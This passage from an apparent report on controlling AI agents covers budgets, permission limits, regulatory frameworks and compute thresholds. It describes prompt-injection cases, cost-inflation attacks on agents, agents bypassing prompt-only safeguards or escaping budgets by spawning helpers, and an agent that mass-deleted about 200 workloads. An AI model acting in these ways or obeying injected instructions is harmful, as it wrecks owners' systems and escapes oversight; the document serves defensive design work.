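Neither rule clearly covers an unwanted purchase by an authorised agent. The transaction did not fail, since the money reached the merchant. The customer authorised the agent, so the bank can reasonably argue that the payment was not fraudulent. The customer can reply that they authorised the agent to buy rice and it bought something else. Reuters' sources said NPCI planned a liability framework for its protocol but gave no details.

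Rules elsewhere leave similar gaps. Aldridge and Krawciw explain that when an American bank customer reports an unauthorised or erroneous electronic transfer, the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision and 45 days to reach a final one. But somebody still has to decide whether an agent's bad choice counts as an error. European rules divide liability for fraud among payment companies partly according to how well each one authenticated the payment, which does not help much when they all authenticated it properly and the agent chose badly.

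The agent's developer should arguably pay when the agent ignored a clear instruction, since only the developer can fix the model. The argument is weaker when the instruction was vague. Telling these cases apart would require a trustworthy record of what the user asked for, which is one reason to want the audit trails in NPCI's plan. The bank is least responsible, because it checked the amount and the identities and could not have known which rice the family likes.

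Most of these disputes will be too small to take to court. The user will usually bear the loss unless a regulator or payment network sets a rule or the merchant accepts returns.

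## Budgets of tokens, calls and time for AI agents

An AI agent costs money to run even when it buys nothing, because its owner pays for each call it makes to a model or another paid service. Payment networks can cap an agent's purchases, but they do not limit this running cost. Developers can limit it with an action budget, a ceiling on how much the agent may use or do. Budgets of tokens, calls and time restrict the agent's own consumption, but a limit on the changes it makes to other people's files and systems comes closer to limiting harm.

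### The $47,000 loop

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a common example of a missing budget, a $47,000 bill from 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when the invoice arrived.

Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups about AI agent "horror stories". ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises what is evidently the same incident and names the company as GetOnStack. One of its agents researching market data asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and neither had a way to end the exchange.

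The evidence for the $47,000 figure is weak. GetOnStack told the story while promoting a product meant to prevent such failures. ZenML gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, leaving more than $21,000 unexplained. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, by Data Party THU, repeats the total and two of the weekly figures, but it summarizes the company's own account, so it is not independent confirmation.

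Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reports a similar but better-sourced case from a study of AI risks by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives the details. A financial services company's agent was correcting errors in the accounting ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. Its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to fix the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved. Each call cost about $3.30 on average, so a limit of 500 calls would have stopped the agent at roughly $1,700.

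The two loops ran up charges at very different rates. If the $47,000 is right, GetOnStack's agents spent about $180 an hour, and someone checking the bill daily could have stopped them early. The accounting agent spent over $50,000 an hour, so a daily check would have come too late.

GetOnStack could probably have set limits with existing tools. Ye and Tan compared eight popular tools for building agents and found that all of them could limit running time and the number of rounds. But a limit on each agent's rounds may not stop two agents from repeatedly calling each other if every new message restarts the count, so the limit has to cover the whole conversation.

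### The terms of an agent contract

Ye and Tan propose that developers write a contract for each agent before it starts, with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The examples below are for an agent that reviews code, and some of them come from the paper.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | the input the agent accepts | a code repository and the number of a proposed change |
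| O | the form and minimum quality of the output | a summary and a list of faults, with 80% of faults correctly identified |
| S | the tools and skills it may use | reading files and running tests |
| R | how much of each resource it may use | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds, $5 |
| T | when it starts and how long it may run | 30 minutes from activation |
| Φ | the conditions for success | it has reviewed every changed file |
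| Ψ | the events that end the run | a budget runs out, time runs out or somebody cancels |

R is a list of separate ceilings, one for each resource. If bᵢ is the budget for resource i and cᵢ(t) is the amount used by time t, the run ends as soon as this holds for any i:

cᵢ(t) ≥ bᵢ

The agent cannot trade one resource for another. If it has made all 50 of its outside calls, it must stop even with 90,000 tokens left. Separate limits make the contract better at catching different kinds of failure. Two agents exchanging short messages would use up their rounds long before their tokens, while an agent that keeps loading long documents would run out of tokens first.

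Ye and Tan also describe a warning based on whichever resource is closest to running out. An agent that has used 40% of its tokens and 90% of its rounds counts as 90% of the way to its limit, and the system could warn its owner at 80%.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent can often start other agents and give them parts of its task. If each new agent came with its own budget, an agent could escape its limit by starting more of them. Ye and Tan prevent this with a conservation law. For every resource r, the total use by all the agents must stay within the original budget:

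sum of cⱼ(r) over all agents j ≤ B(r)

Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens and three sub-agents. It first holds back a reserve, which Ye and Tan put at 10% to 15%, and divides the rest according to how hard it expects each job to be. With a 10% reserve and weights of 3, 2 and 1, the budgets are:

| | Weight | Budget | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3 | 45,000 | 33,000 |
| Analyst | 2 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
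| Writer | 1 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Reserve | | 10,000 | |
| Total | | 100,000 | 88,000 |

The researcher finishes with 12,000 unused tokens, which go back to a shared pool. The pool now holds 22,000 tokens, including the reserve. The writer needs 10,000 more than its budget and takes them from the pool, leaving 12,000.

If the analyst starts two helpers of its own, their budgets have to come out of its 30,000 tokens. The total would be the same if it started 200, so an agent gains nothing by copying itself, at least in tokens. With a limit of 30,000 tokens per agent and no limit on the total, 200 helpers could use 6 million.

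### Four experiments on cost

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with small Gemini models from Google. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. Each pair with a contract had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and their prompts included how much they had left. Pairs without a contract had up to six rounds and no token limit.

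The contracts cut average token use per problem by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. They also made token use more predictable, with a variance 525 times lower. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems (52.9%) with contracts and 42 (60.0%) without. The difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

This saving must have come from the lower limits on rounds and calls and from the prompts, not from the token limit. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have raised the variance to about three times the figure that Ye and Tan report, so no run with a contract can have reached the token limit. The number of model calls fell by half, and the tokens per call fell by about 80%.

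In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics on a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. The paper reports no violations of the conservation law, but this means only that the budgets the parent allocated never added up to more than its own. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. If the parent had allocated all 100,000 tokens and the other agents had used their full shares, the total would have been 116,000.

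In the third experiment, the model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. In the 30-second setting, 26% of the attempts ran out of time, so the time limit probably caused most of the failures.

The fourth compared agents with and without contracts on 24 urgent crisis communication tasks. Those with contracts used 23% fewer tokens and did work of similar quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

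These experiments measured cost, predictability and the quality of the work. None of the tasks could do much damage, so the results cannot show whether a budget reduces harm.

### Why an agent can overshoot its budget

Nobody knows exactly how many tokens a model call will use until it finishes, because the length of the reply varies. A system that checks the balance before each call and subtracts the cost afterwards can therefore exceed its limit. If the budget is B, one call can use at most q tokens and up to n calls run at the same time, the most the agent can use is just under:

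B + n × q

A check that counts only the tokens already used can let an agent exceed its budget. For example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens that has used 99,000 can still make another call. If each call can use up to 20,000 tokens, that call could bring the total to 119,000. If the agent starts ten calls at once, each passes the check against the same remaining 1,000 tokens, and the total could reach 299,000. For a similar reason, US brokers have to count orders when they are entered.

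*Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports a small test from September 2026 in which runs with a one-cent limit stopped only at about 48 cents and 40 cents. These figures are estimates of subscription usage, not invoiced amounts. Bartak acknowledges that the test's protocol called the limit a reservation, although the system stopped runs only after they had crossed it. Spending reached about 48 times the limit, but the limit was tiny. If the excess came from a single step, the same step would push spending less than 5% over a $10 limit.

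The overshoot can be much larger when the check relies on billing data. On Amazon's cloud service, a log records a model call within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). Automatic budget controls can take hours to act, by which time someone with a stolen key could have run up a $14,000 bill. Counting calls is cruder than counting dollars but much faster. The accounting agent's loop lasted less than an hour, so only a limit on calls, or on costs estimated as they arose, would have stopped it in time.

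A system can avoid the overshoot by reserving tokens before each call. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that every call must pass through. The gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the maximum length of the reply, and reserves the total. It makes the call only if the balance covers that total. Afterward, it deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest.

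With 100,000 tokens left and ten calls that could each use 12,000, the gateway starts eight and holds back two. If the first call to finish uses 9,000, its unused 3,000 and the 4,000 never reserved leave 7,000 available. That is still too few for a ninth call, which has to wait for more calls to finish. The gateway checks and sets aside tokens in one step, so it cannot reserve the same tokens for two calls.

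The budget always equals the sum of the tokens used, those reserved for calls in progress and those still available. Total use therefore cannot exceed the budget as long as no call uses more than its reservation. The gateway depends on the model provider to count tokens correctly and cut off long replies. If a call exceeds its reservation, the system ends the run, but only after the guarantee has failed.

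Reservations also make an agent stop earlier than it needs to. If 10,000 tokens were left, the gateway would refuse a 7,000-token request with a maximum reply of 4,000 tokens, even if the actual reply would have been only a few hundred tokens long. A developer can reduce this waste by setting a shorter maximum reply, but that risks cutting off a useful answer.

### Attacks that run up the bill

An outsider can make an agent waste tokens by planting useless text or false error messages in the material it reads. Chen and colleagues cite an attack that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent may still finish its task, so its owner may not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

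A token budget does not limit an agent's total use if the agent can get a new one. Suppose each attempt at a subtask comes with 20,000 tokens. An attacker who makes the subtask fail 50 times can use up a million of the owner's tokens. Chen and colleagues give each subtask one budget for the whole run, so retrying the subtask, renaming it or restarting the agent provides no more tokens.

They set each budget by running the agent on ordinary tasks without attacks, measuring how much the more demanding tasks needed, and adding a margin. An interrupted subtask can draw on a separate recovery pool, which all subtasks share and nothing can refill. The number of recovery attempts is also limited.

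They tested this on simulated customer service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets. Without attacks, the two agents did about equally well and used nearly the same number of tokens. The table gives the results for one of the two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | With budgets | Change in tasks completed |
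|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the agent's history | 274,700 | 212,800 | down 14 percentage points |
| One oversized reply from a tool | 912,800 | about 211,000 | down 3 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | up 5 points |

The budgets helped most against oversized replies, which increased resource use the most. The budgets saved only 5% against false errors, partly because four false errors raised the unprotected agent's use by only about a fifth.

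A hard limit keeps an attacker from running up the bill, but it may also let the attacker make the task fail by using up the budget. When Chen and colleagues removed the recovery pool, the agent completed 21% to 31% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55% to 64% with the pool. The pool seems worth having because it is a fixed part of the total budget and so does not raise the maximum cost.

The tests assume that the attacker can alter what the agent reads but not the gateway or its records. They do not cover an agent that tries to get around its own budget.

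### Limits on the changes an agent makes

An agent can do a lot of damage with very few tokens. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to delete unneeded programs running on shared computers. The "token" in the title is an access credential. Malhotra works on software testing systems at the AI company Anthropic.

One step in the agent's clean-up returned nothing, so the command lost the filter for unneeded workloads and matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training runs that may not have saved their progress. The agent was using its operator's credentials, so it did only what he was allowed to do himself.

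Malhotra recommends limiting every kind of change with an allowance that refills over time. He argues against simply taking away the agent's permission to delete, because a person would then have to do all the routine clean-up. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour for each type of resource and each namespace, a section of the system that typically belongs to one team or project. Once the agent reaches the cap, the system blocks further deletions until the allowance refills. A person can override the cap in an emergency, but not from inside an agent's session.

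Malhotra does not give the size of the cap, but he estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. At the speed of the incident, a cap of 20 would have taken effect after nine seconds.

A refilling limit slows damage but does not cap the total. Twenty deletions an hour allow 480 a day, and an agent that can reach ten namespaces with three types of resource could make 14,400 a day. The limit therefore works only if somebody notices the problem while the total is still small. Malhotra also recommends "tripwires", alerts that go to a person when an agent's activity rises well above normal. One alert revealed that an agent had opened dozens of separate investigations into test failures caused by a single fault.

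The one-time budgets of Chen and colleagues do cap the total, but they suit tasks that end. An agent that cleans up all year would eventually use up any fixed allowance, even if it did its job properly.

How much an agent may do should also depend on whether it can reverse its mistakes. Under Malhotra's test, the system records an action and lets it proceed if the agent can restore the previous state by itself and the damage from a mistake would be acceptable. Otherwise somebody else has to approve the action. For example, an agent may turn a new feature on and off for Anthropic's own staff, but it needs separate approval to release the feature to customers.

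A numerical limit could reflect this by giving more weight to changes that are harder to reverse. With an hourly allowance of 20 units, deleting a file that has a backup might use one unit and deleting one without a backup might use all 20. This would require a record of which files have backups, and such records are often incomplete. Even after the incident, Malhotra could not say how much of the training work was permanently lost.

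All of these limits depend on knowing which agent is making a change. If an agent can choose the name on its requests, it can use up the allowance for one name and start again under another. At Anthropic, a separate program between the agent and the other systems holds the real credentials and adds the agent's identity to every request. Jobs that the agent starts inherit this identity, so they can share its limits, much as sub-agents share their parent's tokens.

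Malhotra still uses written instructions to explain which actions are risky and why. He reports that one such instruction works about 80% of the time, which is useful for avoiding duplicate investigations but not enough to prevent mass deletions. The separate program can refuse the twenty-first deletion regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

A cap on the number of changes works poorly when some changes can do far more harm than others. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a company's only customer database can each count as one deletion, so a cap of 20 deletions allows both. Only a cap of zero would protect the database, and that amounts to withholding permission to delete anything.

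## Permission limits for AI agents

A permission determines which kinds of action an AI agent can take, while a budget limits how many actions it can take or how much they can cost. An agent limited to a few deletions can still delete the most important file, which withholding permission to delete files would prevent.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI relies heavily on permissions. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, in May 2026 and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework mostly lists things they "should consider" and sets no penalties, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

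### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) can be large while its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal) is small, or the other way round. IMDA illustrates this with four versions of a programming agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | sees lists of files but needs approval to read one; cannot write to files or use the web | browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
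| More autonomy | searches and reads any file to find a fault; cannot write to files or reach outside systems | browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features by itself |

In the framework's risk assessment, a wider scope of action makes a failure more severe, while greater autonomy makes one more likely. Restricting an agent's action-space therefore works like a drone's weight limit, which makes a crash less severe but no less likely.

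An agent's action-space includes the systems it can reach. The narrowest access is to a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can run code without affecting other systems. Wider access includes the organisation's own databases, and the widest includes outside services and the web. Outside access raises the severity and likelihood of harm. The agent may leak data to an outside service or overload it with requests, and a web page may contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

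The other part is what the agent can do in each system, especially whether it can write or only read. Read-only access protects records from damage but does not keep them secret, because an agent that reads a customer's medical history may repeat it to the wrong person. IMDA therefore counts access to sensitive data as a separate risk.

Permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can both read customer records and send messages can email the whole customer list to a stranger, which it could not do directly with either permission alone. Somebody therefore has to assess the permissions as a set, which gets harder as the set grows, because 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 30 make 435.

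### Least privilege

Least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the access its current task needs, is much older than AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put it first among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The consensus sets out research priorities, and its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The principle therefore has support among both American and Chinese developers, although the consensus does not bind them. The Singapore Consensus also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

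Singapore's advice illustrates the principle with a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has up-to-date software documentation, and with a company that uses separate agents for IT support and human resources so that neither can reach the other's data. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent that is responsible for it. An agent's permissions should normally expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Users should not be able to give an agent access that they do not have themselves.

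If P stands for a set of permissions, the rule is roughly:

P(agent) ⊆ P(user) ∩ P(task)

An agent may do something only if its user is allowed to do it and the task requires it. When an agent has to delegate, its helpers' permissions must be a subset of its own, according to a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026). Under this rule, an agent that cannot open the payroll file could not gain access to it by starting a helper that can.

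Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is easy to enforce but can be very loose. The Anthropic agent that deleted about 200 workloads never exceeded its operator's permissions. Only a limit based on the task would have stopped it, but setting that limit would have required someone to know beforehand which workloads were unneeded, and the agent's task was to find that out.

Least privilege works best for tasks whose needs are predictable. IMDA acknowledges that most authorisation systems still use fixed permissions set in advance, while agents in more complex settings need permissions that change with the task and the risk. These systems also work poorly when an agent serves several people with different access rights.

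Such an agent might give one user information that only another is allowed to see. Knovel Engineering, a Singaporean consultancy, tested for this in an agent that answers business questions at the property company City Developments Limited. The testers used seven user accounts and four subject areas. They logged in as a user with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden subjects. For example, a property employee might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

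This test is less conclusive than weighing a drone, because a failed attempt to extract a hotel's revenue shows only that one series of questions did not work. An inspector can be more certain after reading the access settings, provided that the database, rather than the agent, enforces them.

### Instructions and structural controls

An agent's prompt, the text that tells it how to behave, can forbid payments, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers what it calls structural controls, such as removing the payment tool or having the surrounding software reject every call to it. It also recommends building a required sequence of steps into the software instead of asking the agent to follow it.

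The framework applies this advice to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant controlled through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. Its developers released it with few security controls, and its settings are permissive by default. IMDA recommends that the system itself enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt. Users also word their prompts differently, so if a company relies on prompts, the same limit will vary from user to user.

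Fixed rules are a poor way to recognise some harms, however. Abusive text can take so many forms that a model checking each message will probably catch more of it than a list of banned words. The framework recommends more monitoring or human review wherever a control is less reliable. It seems reasonable to use fixed rules to limit what an agent can access and a model to check what the agent writes.

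### A payroll agent

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent works out pay and government contributions, checks expense claims and pays the staff. IMDA's framework includes the company's account as a case study, and the agent's permissions are among the strictest in the framework.

Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues a digital credential valid only for that month. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense rules and the most the agent may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a buffer.

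Salary figures, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer's hardware. The agent never receives them. It works with reference codes for employees and general reasons why an item needs attention, so an attacker who tricked it into revealing all the data it had would not obtain anyone's salary.

Every action the agent attempts goes through the protected hardware, which checks it against the credential and blocks it if the credential does not permit it. The system records every attempt, including blocked ones, in a tamper-evident log.

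Suppose base salaries total $500,000 and the buffer is 5%, so the ceiling is $525,000. If the agent tries to transfer $5 million, the hardware blocks the transfer, whether the agent made a reasoning mistake or followed an instruction hidden in an expense claim. The hardware would not block a false claim that fits the rules, as long as the total stays under $525,000. It also could not detect an extra zero that the director had typed into the ceiling. The amount at risk from the agent alone is therefore roughly the $25,000 buffer, which the director can reduce.

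The case study reports no attacks on the system and no count of blocked actions, so it shows how a company can design such limits but not how well they work. Payroll is also unusually well suited to these limits because the task is nearly the same every month and the director knows in advance what it requires.

### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official told reporters that agents' high autonomy and high permissions are sources of risk.

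Item 6 of the Opinions, in the English translation published in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- those that only the user may make
- those that an agent may make if the user authorises it
- those that an agent may make autonomously

The user keeps the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to have the final say over them. The agent must never go beyond what the user has authorised.

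The text does not say which decisions belong in which group, such as whether an agent may pay a bill or delete a file without asking. Chi Cheng (迟骋), a lawyer who spoke at a conference reported by 宁 (2026) in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外*, suggested that agents handle low-risk errands such as booking tickets, while users handle the disposal of assets and changes to their legal status themselves or confirm each one separately. Li Shigang (李世刚), a law professor at Fudan University, saw a difficulty with a similar proposal at the same event: people disagree widely about which personal and property interests are major.

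A company with a narrower job for its agent can be more definite. Dayos, another of Singapore's case studies, is a business software company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The resulting three tiers resemble China's three groups:

| Nearest group in the Opinions | What the Dayos agent does | Share of requests | Examples |
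|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | resolves the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer later audits a sample | 60% | password resets, access requests |
| With authorisation | finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve | 30% | changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems |
| Reserved for people | nothing | 10% | software releases, security changes, changes to permissions |

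Dayos describes every action in the top row as reversible. That is true of a password reset but less clearly true of an access request. If the company grants access by mistake, it can withdraw it an hour later, but the employee may already have read a confidential file. Reversibility, like read-only access, does more to limit damage to a system than to prevent the loss of confidential information.

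#### The legal force of the Opinions

Commentators describe the document differently. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines". So does the University of Hong Kong's note *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), which contrasts the document's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. Geopolitechs, in the commentary accompanying the translation, says that sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and product recalls, which sounds more like binding regulation.

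The text supports the weaker description for now. Most of it assigns work to government departments and encourages companies. Item 11 tells regulators to decide which uses of agents are permissible in sensitive sectors and to apply filing, testing and recalls there "in accordance with laws". It relies on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation for everyday office work and entertainment. The document sets no penalties and no start date for any duty, and item 5 calls for faster research into regulations that do not yet exist.

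A developer whose agent makes a decision that should have been the user's would therefore have trouble identifying the exact limit it had broken. The developer might still have broken another law, such as the personal information law. The agencies behind the Opinions also regulate Chinese developers, so few of them are likely to treat the document as optional.

More specific measures have followed. In September, according to 虎嗅网, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework listed the risks of agents separately, from design to shutdown. In November, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-regulation pact for agents, according to 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The Opinions had called for industry rules of this kind.

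The same month, 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reported that agents preinstalled on phones would need certification. This could strengthen the permission rules if certifiers test what an agent can do. The scheme would also resemble the approval of passenger drones more than the exemption of light ones, since an official would examine the product before anyone could use it.

### Law and software architecture

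The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill in the US Senate, relies more on duties of loyalty and registration than on hard limits. A duty of loyalty generally requires whoever owes it to put another person's interests first, and registration makes it easier to find out who is responsible. Neither stops an agent from acting. If an agent with full access to a savings account empties it, a duty may help the owner recover the money, but a permission limit could have prevented the withdrawal.

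A duty can nevertheless cover harms that permissions miss. An agent that is allowed to book hotels might always choose the hotel that pays its developer the highest commission. Each booking would be within its permissions, and no access setting would reveal the problem. A duty of loyalty would at least give the customer grounds to complain.

The legal scholar Deven Desai argues that software architecture can restrain an AI agent more firmly than law restrains a human one. His argument is plausible. A company can forbid its payroll clerk to pay more than $525,000 and can dismiss or sue one who disobeys, but a clerk with access to the bank account can still send the money. With Terminal 3's agent, the hardware blocks the payment. Threats of punishment also do little to control software, which makes a restraint that works without them more valuable.

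According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts similarly consider catastrophic predictions about agents overstated, because they depend on agents having unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they argue, people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and access restrictions, or shut an agent down. Many American experts worry that an agent could get around such limits or find other sources of money and computing power.

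The two groups are partly talking about different situations. As with payment limits, architecture restrains an agent only if the agent cannot bypass the check. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age. An owner can control its own agent's permissions, but other people are responsible for the security of their own systems.

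### Agents that operate a whole computer

Permissions are most precise when a service offers separate operations to other software. A shop might offer separate operations for searching its products, placing an order and changing the delivery address, and an agent's owner could allow only the search. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, contrasts this with agents that work through the screen. Such an agent looks at an image of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, and then looks at the result.

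All of these actions need only permission to see the screen, move the pointer and use the keyboard, so access controls cannot distinguish a click on "search" from a click on "delete account". Distinguishing them requires a system that can interpret the screen, which will usually be another AI model. The limit is then no longer hard, because it depends on a model that can make mistakes or be manipulated by text on the page.

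Agents that type commands pose a milder form of this problem. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs approval in each session to edit them. It also needs approval to run commands in the shell, the text interface through which a user can control most of a computer, but that approval can be permanent for a project or a type of command. If a developer permanently approves a command that downloads documentation, a later command could begin the same way and then write an unexpected file. Tencent says its monitoring can require new approval in such a case, so the protection depends on the monitoring detecting the difference.

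Google and three Singaporean government agencies tested agents that operate a computer on three tasks: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety and helping citizens apply for social assistance. In the social assistance test, the agent was given personal details that the application did not require, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in a significant number of cases. In its reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated entering everything it had been given as a requirement. Limiting the agent's permission to filling in this form could not have prevented the error, because the agent entered the unnecessary details in the form it was allowed to use.

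In the chatbot tests, the researchers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions for the agent. In some instances the agent went to whatever web address the chatbot gave it. IMDA suggests a list of approved websites as one remedy. This restores a hard limit at a coarser level, since the browser can block an address without interpreting the page. The list works well for an agent that needs only one government form, but much less well for one that needs its user's email, because access to that one site lets the agent write to anyone and perhaps reset the passwords of other accounts.

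Online services also have an interest in restricting these agents, but they may have limited power to do so. Perplexity's browser contains an assistant that can search Amazon, compare prices and place orders through the user's account. Amazon called this unauthorised access and won a preliminary injunction. 冀 reports that a federal appeals court set the injunction aside in August 2026, reasoning that the user was the one accessing Amazon and the assistant was a tool. According to 宁, it sent the case back to the lower court, so the dispute is not over.

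The ruling makes sense as a matter of consumer choice, since it would be odd if a disabled customer could lawfully press a button but not have software press it for them. But it also means that the agent can do everything the account allows. In the notation above, P(agent) equals P(user), whatever the task. 冀, who favours letting the user's consent decide, concedes that one general authorisation may not match what a particular task requires.

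The remaining option is to restrict the computer the agent uses instead of its individual clicks. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data, and recommends letting the user take over whenever an agent needs a password. An owner can go further by giving the agent a separate computer or account with no saved cards, no private files and a short list of approved sites. This greatly reduces what the agent can see, though it can still click on anything it does see. It also makes the agent less convenient, because people mainly want it for jobs that involve their own email, files and accounts. Each of these that the owner adds brings the agent's permissions closer to the owner's own.

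## Proposed ceilings on training compute and on agency

Permissions and budgets restrict what a deployed AI agent can do. Some proposals would instead limit the underlying model, much as drone law limits the aircraft, so that the limit applies no matter who uses the model. Most would cap training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A newer proposal would cap a model's agency, roughly how firmly and independently it pursues goals.

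### How to count training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with a decimal point. The usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

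Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

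The formula covers only the main stage of training. Developers then usually have the model attempt tasks and learn from its scores, which takes compute both to generate the text of each attempt and to learn from it. A legal limit therefore has to specify which stages count.

### Thresholds and prohibitions

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but may still release the model.

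The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would set a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update reports that the Department of Energy would have to start testing models above that threshold within 90 days of enactment. Developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

Other proposals would prohibit anything above a compute threshold. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggested two ceilings in *Keep the Future Human* (2025): 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the second ceiling equals the full output of 100,000 H100s. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so under this ceiling a model the size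 of Llama 3.1 could produce some 120 million tokens a second, enough for over a million copies working at 100 tokens a second each. The ceiling on running speed would therefore hardly restrict a model of that size, though it could restrict a much larger one.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would postpone superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades. The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further training an existing model with more than 10²³. Llama 3.1 was trained with 38 times as many operations as the first limit allows.

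| Law or proposal | Training operations | What happens above the number |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | testing, reporting and security duties |
| US Senate bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ | government testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | a pause, then a federal charter |
| Treaty draft | 10²⁴ | prohibition |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | prohibition |

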